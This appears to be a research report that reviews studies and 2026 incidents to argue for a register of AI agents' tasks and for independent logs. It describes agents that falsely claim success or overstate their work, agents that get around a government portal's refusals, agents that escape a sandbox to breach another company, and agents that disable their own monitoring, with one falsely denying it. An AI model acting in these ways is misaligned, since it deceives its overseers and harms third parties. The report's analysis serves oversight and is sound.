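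Guo and colleagues tested agents that were certain to meet an obstacle, so their results don't show how often agents meet one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied tasks that agents could complete but sometimes failed. It used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of models. Software checked the company's database at the end of each conversation. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these (36% of failures and about 6% of all conversations), the agent told the customer that it had done something, such as paying a refund, when the database showed it had not.

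False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. If checking explains the difference, giving airlines or customers a way to verify an agent's work might make false reports rarer as well as easier to catch. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one of the three settings allowed such checks and that setting produced only 15 false successes.

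He also examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, where each agent records its own status in a database. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result. Agents using the other two designs recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs where they recorded a status. The agents used old models such as GPT-4o, so the exact rate may not apply today. But the two designs that always recorded success illustrate the danger of relying on Agent2Agent's "completed" state, which the working agent also sets itself.

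Agents make false reports more often when their instructions urge them to report success. *DecepEval* (2026) compares such instructions with neutral ones and finds higher deception rates in all three kinds of task. In one case, the instructions warned that an honest report of unchanged code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood that a defect remained, but overstated how much it had finished. An operator paid for each completed task would have a motive to write such instructions, which is a reason to keep the instructions with the task's record.

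### Plans and what agents did next

Most experiments on declarations test whether agents follow a list of steps, not whether they stay within limits. These experiments still show how much a reader can infer from an agent's stated plan.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans for simulated household tasks, website tasks and software repairs. The agent then chose one action at a time. It could see its plan but was not forced to follow it. Software checked whether the agent carried out every declared step in order, allowing extra actions in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12% for one model's software repairs to 68% for another's website tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, and none with more than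 ten.

These percentages are unreliable. Two people checked 100 of the household runs, and their judgments agreed only weakly with the software's, with kappa scores of 0.31 and 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35. Even with the full record, it is apparently hard to tell whether an agent "looked for the mug" before it "went to the kitchen". It is easier to tell whether the agent spent more than €300, which is another reason to declare limits instead of steps.

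Plan ratings also predicted success poorly. Oota and colleagues had a model rate the household plans, and the correlation between rating and task success was never above 0.18. Marta could therefore approve a sensible plan and still have little idea whether it would work.

Departing from a plan isn't necessarily bad. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix. They calculated compliance as the cube root of the product of three fractions: the share of required phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a fraction that falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that found and fixed the code but skipped both test phases would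 score (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

Two of the models complied with the plan significantly more in successful repairs. But GPT-5 mini often skipped the first test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which seems sensible. Some agents failed under the standard plan because they wrote a faulty test and kept trying to satisfy it, but succeeded when they had no plan. A register should therefore record departures from the plan and the reasons for them, without treating each one as misconduct.

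Bu, Li and colleagues (2026) present SPADE-Bench as a test of strategic deception. According to Smyth and colleagues, the benchmark scores how far an agent's actions diverge from its declared plan when it works with simulated tools and under pressure added by the researchers. An agent might diverge to deceive somebody, but it might also diverge because it found a better method. The results also do not show how often agents would diverge without the added pressure.

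*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether six models followed instructions about how to work, such as opening files one at a time. None complied under the default conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its runs but bypassed it every time. Compliance was 97%, however, on tasks involving audit trails. Shin argues that nobody can reliably detect the broken promises from the agent's words alone.

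### Tests of remedies

Several of these studies also tried to make agents more reliable. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) describes the proposal closest to a task register, which adds reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks whether the plan leaves open a choice that could change the result, and if so asks the user. Before reporting, it checks whether it changed its approach and whether the evidence supports its conclusion. In a task register, the first review would improve the declaration, and the later ones would identify missing amendments and test the close-out report.

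The reviews use a method called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Software groups related pieces of code or records of the agent's actions, links the groups, and keeps a pointer from each piece to its source. Codex can then inspect the evidence for a decision without rereading everything, but it still has to judge that evidence.

Sun and colleagues tried the reviews on five research tasks, running each task once with them and once without. In one task, the agent had to choose the best version of a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. Without the reviews, it chose a version that seemed 3.3 percentage points more accurate. With them, it found that eight of the extra training examples came from the data meant for testing and rejected that version. In another task, all four checks of an outside service had passed, but the reviewing agent noticed that they used a stored response.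 It corrected its report to say that the live connection remained untested.

Five pairs of runs are too few to estimate how often such reviews help, especially because the researchers built the tasks around known problems. In one pair, the agent without reviews also disclosed its key assumption, but only after acting on it. The review helped there because the user was asked about the assumption before the agent acted.

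False alarms could be a serious problem. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues asked models whether records of real coding sessions contained a decision that the user should hear about. With the evidence graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that contained such a decision, but also 84% of those that didn't. Marta would soon stop reading its warnings. GLM-5.3 raised false alarms in only 16% of the sessions without such a decision, but it caught just 54% of the sessions with one.

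Having a second model read the transcript works poorly. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best of five models scored 0.64 on the customer-service conversations, apparently because confident closing messages misled the checking models as well. A much simpler program that checked for telltale word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks not used to build it.

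If staff checked the 10% of conversations that this program ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best model. Half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The program did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail, or the reverse. He recommends using it to decide what to check first, and checking the database directly where the stakes are high.

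OverclaimBench also used a model as a judge, but gave it an easier task. Software had already established which files the agent read, so the judge only had to interpret the agent's report. A register could divide the work the same way.

Instructions help somewhat. When Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report any problems, unreported failures fell from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi-k2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, which led to more successful repairs, although compliance with the plan clearly rose for only one of the four models.

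Changing what the agent can do had larger effects in some tests. In *The Compliance Gap*, removing the tools for delegating work raised compliance from 0% to 75%, which supports giving agents narrow credentials instead of relying on their promises. When Oota and colleagues replaced the agent's free choice of actions with software that controlled how it carried out its plan, one model's success on household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. However, the best-performing software tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so the extra attempts probably explain part of the gain.

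### Applying the results to deployed agents

The share of misleading reports depends too much on the task for any laboratory figure to serve as a general rate. It was about 55% of all runs in OverclaimBench and 6% in Advani's customer-service conversations. Even if agents behaved the same at work as they do in tests, an operator would need to know how often its own tasks are long, tedious or impossible before using either figure.

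These experiments also attached no lasting consequences to a false report. A real customer who never receives her refund will complain, and the company might then replace the agent or change its instructions. A register could strengthen that feedback, but it could also encourage false reports if operators were ranked by their completion rates. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may already reward agents for appearing to finish, since a report that admits a gap can look worse than one that claims success. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has attributed false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, to a similar reward.

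Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Smyth and colleagues used ordinary-looking requests to make this less likely. If agents are more honest when they think they are being watched, the real rates of dishonesty could be higher than the measured ones.

Newer models do not necessarily report more honestly. After the problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never hid that a requested document did not exist, but it failed to report 62.5% of the files it could not open. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

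Stronger models released since then may produce fewer misleading reports because they finish more of their work. Without subagents, Claude Opus 5 left 28 of 100 reviews incomplete, and the less capable Sonnet 5 left 74. But Smyth and colleagues found no sign, within either the Claude or the GPT family, that more capable models were more honest about the reviews they did not finish.

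## Records of deployed agents at work

Agents also write unreliable reports when they do real programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 work reports they sampled. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done.

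The developers in these studies did not declare their agents' tasks, limits or endpoints. The closest equivalents to a declaration and a completion report are the plan an agent states as it works and its last message to the user, which usually describes what it did. The studies can therefore show how an agent's plan, actions and report differ, but not whether agents stay within a declared scope.

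### Where the records come from

Both studies use SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The developers chose to install a logging tool and publish the logs with their code (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, *SWE-chat*, 2026). The collection now has almost 18,000 sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release with 5,851 sessions, 83% of them with Anthropic's Claude Code.

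People who volunteer their logs are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most, and they work on public code. Yang and colleagues add that a session may leave no log if the developer gave up on it, so some of the worst failures could be missing.

The main studies also share data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues used its labels to find disputed reports. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

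### How far agents depart from their plans

The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contain 355,942 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file or running a command. They sorted the calls into six types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising work, and other. A language model picked out the steps that each agent had said it would take, and software sorted those steps into the same types by their wording. The *divergence* between a plan P and a log L is

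Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Here |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of types that occurs in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if every planned type appears in the planned order, and 1 if none appears.

Suppose the travel company asks a coding agent to fix the bug that charged Anna twice for her hotel. The agent plans five steps and takes five:

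| Step | Plan | Type | Log | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the payment code | Read | Read the payment code | Read |
| 2 | Look up the card company's instructions online | Network | Edit the code | Write |
| 3 | Edit the code | Write | Run the tests | Execute |
| 4 | Run the tests | Execute | Look up the card company's instructions online | Network |
| 5 | Write a note for Marta | Write | Edit the code again | Write |

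The longest common subsequence is read, write, execute, write. Its length is 4, so the divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

The measure correctly shows that one of the five steps is missing, but it identifies the wrong one. The agent looked up the instructions, though later than planned. It never wrote the note, but the measure counts its second edit as the note because both have the same type. Six broad types are enough to study thousands of sessions, but a task register would have to compare specific items, such as a named file or a payment.

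In the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log, the average divergence was 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Users probably prompted some of these departures. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, and an objection can make the original plan obsolete. The divergence score does not distinguish changes the user requested from changes the agent made on its own.

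Divergence also didn't predict whether a developer would later change the agent's code (odds ratio for high versus low divergence 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Departing from the plan is therefore a poor sign of bad work, at least when the plan is a list of steps.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich next measured whether the report R was closer to the plan or to the log. They calculated the share of the report's steps that appear, in order, in each of the two, and subtracted one share from the other:

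Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose the coding agent reports that it looked up the instructions, edited the code, ran the tests and wrote Marta a note. All four steps appear in order in the plan, but the log has only the first three, so Marta would look for a note that doesn't exist. The result is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and a positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

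Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median score was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as the agent diverged further from its plan (a correlation of 0.55). Reports were typically closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and closer to the plan when the agent had departed furthest from it. This relationship hardly changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accounted for the lengths of the three records.

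The sorting method could explain some of the effect. Software classified plans and reports by their wording but actions by the command the agent ran. If an agent writes "check the tests" in both its plan and its report, the software might label both as reading, while the log correctly records that the agent executed something. The plan would then match the report but not the log, even though the agent did what it said it would. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the result doesn't show that agents mean to mislead anyone.

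If the effect is real, it makes a common way of reviewing agents' work less reliable. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work. When they reviewed the results, several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One said, "I just look at the plan." Comparing the agent's report with the plan would often show that they matched, particularly when the agent had done something else.

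Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and watching an agent live matters less when it finishes in a minute and the developer can test the result. They also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, and some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language. Marta would be in that position with almost any report from a coding agent.

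### What reports leave out

On average, a final report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the session. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

These figures understate how much of the work the reports cover. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, such a report could cover at most 7% of the session, even if one claim was "I updated all twelve payment files". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared only the last message with the log of the whole session. Claude Code users typically sent five messages per session in Tang and colleagues' data, so the last report may describe only the last request. A close-out report on a single task would probably cover more of the work.

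Marta needs to know about only the few of the 59 actions that could cause trouble. In this collection, 1,148 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for software to list them all in the close-out report, whether or not the agent mentions them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but their method failed a manual check. They matched some claims to the log with simple rules and used a language model to label the rest, finding no support for 35.3% of claims overall. They then reviewed by hand 99 of the claims the model had labeled, and agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.185). The model had labeled 67% of these claims as supported, while the researchers labeled 36% as supported. They therefore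 drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims.

The one-in-eleven figure depends partly on the same model, which helped match claims to actions. But if the model matched them too readily, reports would look more complete than they were, so the true share of actions mentioned should be no higher than one in eleven.

The hand check found some clear examples. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push.

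### How often reports are false

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem with the automatic judge by reading the reports themselves. One researcher compared each report with the session's records, and another checked the verdicts. They labelled a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support. Of the 435 reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. They describe the resulting 37.24% as a finding about their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because they could not settle every claim.

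To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, the study examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then corrected or admitted were false. Overstated success was the largest category, at 69.3%. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the requested change was never delivered. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version, and the new one had not started. A close-out form with a box for "tests passed" would have caught neither error. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, and less visible ones may be of other kinds.

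Other researchers report much lower rates because they counted different things. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to look for severe cases of agents overselling their success. A case was severe if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. An error did not count as severe if the user could see it at a glance and little depended on it.

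In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used a separate collection of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Their software scored how well the agent's description of each pull request matched the size and kind of change. It caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample that people had labelled.

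| Study | Material | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports from SWE-chat | Any false or unsupported claim | 37.24% of reports |
| Transluce | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| Transluce | 3,627 of its own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of sessions |
| Gong and colleagues | 23,247 pull requests by five agents | Description clearly mismatched the code | 1.7% of pull requests |

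The low rate for pull requests is compatible with Yang and colleagues' high one because Gong and colleagues compared the description with the code but did not test whether the code worked. The description "Fixed the duplicate charge" could match an edit to the payment code even if customers were still paying twice. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their edits. Agents seem fairly good at describing what they changed but worse at judging what the change achieved.

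Gong and colleagues classified 432 pull request descriptions that were at least partly wrong. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the agent had not made. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions clearly did not match the changes, and 80.0% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but it does not prove that the descriptions caused the rejections.

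### Who corrects the errors

Tang and colleagues looked for moments when a developer objected to something an agent had done. They found 16,118, of which 22.58% involved an agent misreporting the state of its work and 38.33% involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. For example, some agents had been asked to mark tasks as done only after the user approved them, but marked them without approval, which in a register would mean closing their own entries.

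In 10.20% of the episodes, the agent went beyond what the developer had asked for, sometimes by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. Nine in ten of all the episodes only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But these developers were there to object, and an agent working overnight would have no one to stop it. The study also cannot include mistakes that nobody noticed.

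Agents seldom found their own errors. Only 9.33% of the episodes had a resolution visible in the session. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected, and in 3% it corrected itself without prompting.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The total amount of misreporting therefore may not have risen. The increase in share was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed agents in code editors and on the command line separately. Part of the increase may reflect a shift towards the command line, where misreporting was a larger share of the problems.

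In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, correcting a false report took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three) and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time (median under six). These figures include repairing or finishing the work. In one case, an agent reported that the number of pending jobs had gone from six to fourteen, when there were actually ten. The agent had to correct the number in the conversation and in a saved file, then deliver the file again. A register should keep both versions of a corrected close-out report, as with an amended declaration, so that anyone who relied on the old one can find out that it changed.

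### Automatic checks of the claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It splits a report into claims, compares each with the records from before the report, and quotes the evidence for its verdict. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had found among disputed claims.

The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the usual summary score, which gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. The simpler request scored 80.42%.

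This is much more encouraging than Advani's test, in which models that read whole customer-service transcripts did little better than guessing. The measures and tasks differ, but FaithDetector uses a newer model and must find evidence for each claim, which should make it harder for a confident closing message to mislead it. But the same team designed the detector and wrote the answer key, so both may contain the same mistakes.

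FaithDetector was also sometimes too strict. An agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, and the detector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, although that installation normally creates it. Yang and colleagues recommend using the detector to help reviewers, who would still make the decision. They also warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

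### Commerce, administration and customer service

All the field evidence above concerns software development. Studying other kinds of work would require records of both what the agent said and what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two datasets of agents using ordinary computer and phone screens. One contained only actions and screen positions, with no text from the agent, and they did not process the other in time. Advani's customer-service conversations include both the agents' messages and the resulting database changes, but they are simulated.

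Even for coding, public logs cover only a tiny part of agents' work. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed a sample of 13 million sessions from GitHub Copilot's traffic in June 2026. They studied the demands on computing systems and did not check whether the agents' reports were accurate, but companies with this much data could presumably do so as Yang and colleagues did.

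Error rates could be higher or lower in other work. A payment ledger shows whether Anna received €309, while it can take days to discover that a bug is still there. But a developer can usually read the code and run it again, whereas a customer who is told that her complaint "has been passed to the hotel" has no way to check that it was.

### What a register should take from the log

These studies treat the action log as the true account, but the log can have gaps too. It is usually written by the software that passes messages to the model and carries out its actions, often called the *harness*. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the log. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts a single action at a time. If the model requests three at once, SWE-agent rejects the request and records neither the request nor the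 rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of its 28 logs had gaps for this or a similar reason, and nothing in the logs revealed them.

Hashing the log does not solve this problem, because a false log can have a valid hash. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out or invent text in 28 runs, and the hashes were valid every time. Careful reading doesn't help enough either, since the best model tested as a reader noticed about half of the logs that the researchers had altered.

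A second record, made outside the harness, worked much better. Dai and colleagues' test environment kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model and of the programs that ran. Comparing the ledger with the log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that a separate source is necessary because a log that omits a forbidden action can look identical to the log of an agent that never took it. The paper suggests either a gateway that every relevant action must pass through or a record of the action's effects.

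In the record of Anna's refund, the agent wrote only the last line. Errors from the field studies support the same division of work:

| Entry | Best source | What went wrong when agents supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and amendments | The software in which the person gives approval | A question tool returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent recorded sixteen decisions that the user had never made |
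| Actions, especially irreversible ones | A gateway, or the harness's log checked against a second record | An agent reported a push that was not in the log |
| Quantities | Software that counts the items | An agent reported fourteen pending jobs instead of ten |
| Test results | The full output of the testing program | An agent filtered the output of a code check down to one line and reported "All clean" |
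| Version delivered | The system that stores or runs the code | An agent reported that its fix was in a pull request that had closed an hour before the fix existed |

Claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", are the hardest to check because no single action in the log proves them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each of these claims to the action that verified it, and marking any claim that has no such action. For the duplicate charge, that action might be a test booking that produced exactly one payment. Without such a check, the register would show that the agent had edited the payment code and that nobody had yet confirmed the repair.

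The agent would still have to explain why it departed from the plan and what it did not check. Yang and colleagues show how this could have worked for an agent that tested a plug-in with a simulated program, then assured the user it would start normally. When the user tried it, it froze. In a faithful report, the agent would have said that the simulated test had passed and that the agent had not yet tried the real program.

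## Incidents in which agents left their assigned task

The coding agents in the field studies mostly wasted the time of developers who had chosen to use them. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed that their agents had got into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. Agents that OpenAI was testing entered an Australian government statistics portal in June and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

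Four questions help show what a task register could have changed. Would the task declaration have looked harmless? Who, if anyone, would have seen the agent depart from it? Would the victim have known whom to contact? Would a close-out report have revealed what happened? No register existed, so the answers are inferences from what companies and officials have disclosed.

### The Medicare statistics portal

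On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the agent as an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI was both the agent's operator and its principal.

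An OpenAI agent visited a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it apparently began with routine requests of the kind academics make there. When the portal refused some of them, the agent got around the blocks and opened non-public files. Services Australia, which runs the portal, said the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

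| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers the breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the email to the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 24 September | The government releases the terms of reference for a rapid review | 98 |
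| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 of the review's recommendations | 145 |

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

A declaration of this task would have looked harmless because the goal was an ordinary statistical question. The choice of model was a better warning sign. If the declaration had also stated that an experimental model would use the open internet with reduced safeguards, a reviewer might have asked for tighter limits.

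Those limits determine whether the departure would have been visible. OpenAI could hardly have listed every website the agent might need, but it could have restricted the agent to public information and required it to stop when a site refused access. The agent would then have left its scope as soon as it worked around a block. OpenAI's records revealed the breach in August, so software comparing the agent's actions with the limits might have caught it in June. Services Australia's portal had refused the agent access, but the government began its review only after hearing from OpenAI, so the agency probably hadn't noticed.

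If the agent's requests had carried an identifier linked to a register, Services Australia could have traced them to OpenAI, provided it noticed them. The actual difficulty was that OpenAI, which knew whose portal its agent had entered, wrote to a public mailbox, and the message took five days to reach the cyber security centre. To fix this, a register would need to list emergency contacts for the services that agents visit, as well as the people responsible for the agents.

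A close-out report from the agent might not have helped. OpenAI has not published what the agent reported. An agent that found the spending figures could have delivered them without saying how it got them, and agents in controlled tests often left out awkward facts. A report that software compiled from the log could have listed the refusals and the files left on the server. OpenAI would then have had the evidence in June, but someone would still have had to read it and tell Australia.

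### Australia's response

The *Terms of Reference* for the review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led, cover incident reporting, AI companies' duty to notify and cooperate, coordination within government, the adequacy of the law, and the security of government networks. Neither the terms nor the recommendations that news outlets have described mention identifying agents or giving notice of what agents are about to do.

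Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the recommendations include mandatory reporting by AI companies, but recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Recommendation 4 is to encourage companies to report incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those that do. Recommendation 8 is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The government has not released the review's findings.

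The ministers' own plans go further, with a proposed law that would require companies developing the most advanced AI to disclose incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models, and maintain security controls during development and after release, iTnews reported. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. Reuters reported that the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told Parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. Both acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify anyone.

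A duty to report incidents would probably have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, so a three-day deadline starting at discovery would have brought the notice forward by at most a few weeks. Most of the delay came before discovery, and a close-out report in June that included the refusals from the log could have shortened that part too.

Such reports could be more reliable if independent evaluators had "employee-like access" to AI companies' systems and activities. A parliamentary committee has since recommended this access in its final report, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee does not propose a task register, but evaluators with that access could compare a sample of declarations with the logs, without the company having to publish details of its experiments.

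The government is also making its systems harder to enter. The minister for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform, and the Home Affairs department has ordered that government systems be checked by March 2027 for weaknesses that agents could exploit. These measures would help even against agents whose operators would never register them.

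### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, agents taking part in a security evaluation escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached systems that Hugging Face used to run its service. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that OpenAI ran the evaluation without sufficient safeguards to keep the models from compromising another company's systems.

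A declaration of this task would have looked risky because it described a test of AI models' security skills. A reviewer might still have approved it on the assurance that the agents would stay inside the sandbox. The declaration would have recorded that limit without enforcing it. To be useful, it would have needed to include evidence that somebody had tested the sandbox.

These agents left their task more clearly than the agent in the Medicare case, which was supposed to visit public websites and went too far on one of them. Any contact with Hugging Face's internal systems was presumably outside the scope of their task. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, says the danger developed through a sequence of actions across several systems and could not be seen in a single output. Software that monitored the sandbox's connections could have sent an alert without analyzing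 the whole sequence. But it would have had to run where the agents could not alter it, and a log kept inside the sandbox might have missed what they did after leaving.

Hadfield and colleagues write that the agents were "eventually" traced to OpenAI, which suggests that Hugging Face did not immediately know whom to contact. Identifiers might not have solved this. The Scimex expert says that the agent obtained credentials along the way, and someone reading the logs might see only the account they belonged to. If a register had listed security evaluations in progress, Hugging Face could have asked the register's keeper which companies were running one that week. The list would probably have to be confidential, since it would show attackers when companies were testing powerful agents.

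A close-out report could easily have made the task look successful because, according to the expert, the agent was pursuing its assigned goal throughout and might have truthfully reported reaching it. The report would have shown the breach only if it listed the systems the agent had entered, using evidence from outside the sandbox.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. A task register could use a simpler threshold and require operators to report any departure that reaches somebody else's systems, even if the damage is small or unknown. That would also cover the Medicare case, which Australian officials described as minor.

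### An agent's false denial

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

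Since the instructions were routine, declarations based on them would probably have looked harmless too, and might not have made clear what the agents were allowed to do. Suppose Marta's travel company tells an agent to speed up its booking system, and the agent turns off some monitoring because it slows the system down. The declared goal neither permits nor forbids this. A register could avoid the ambiguity by forbidding agents, in every task, from changing the software that monitors them, and the agents' credentials should enforce that rule.

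The departure happened inside OpenAI's own systems, so contacting the operator was not a problem. Outsiders learned of it only because OpenAI chose to publish it. A register that a regulator could query might have changed that, but only if OpenAI had been required to record the departure in it.

The agent had already denied what it did, so its own close-out report would probably have been false too. OpenAI must have had other evidence that the denial was untrue. The agent had also interfered with the software meant to check on it, which is a stronger reason to keep a separate log than the errors in ordinary work reports. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends keeping logs in the systems where an agent acts, out of the agent's reach. This case supports that advice, though Mitiga may profit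 from it.

### Practice forms and simulations that were real

Two incidents at Anthropic show how much can depend on the exact wording of a declaration. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government.

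The declaration would have looked harmless, but if it had allowed only the practice site, software could have blocked the first application, which might have prevented the whole incident. Without an identifier on the request, the department might have had no way to tell whose agent had filed the form. The close-out report could have been misleading even though "form submitted" was true. A useful report would also have given the address where the agent submitted the form.

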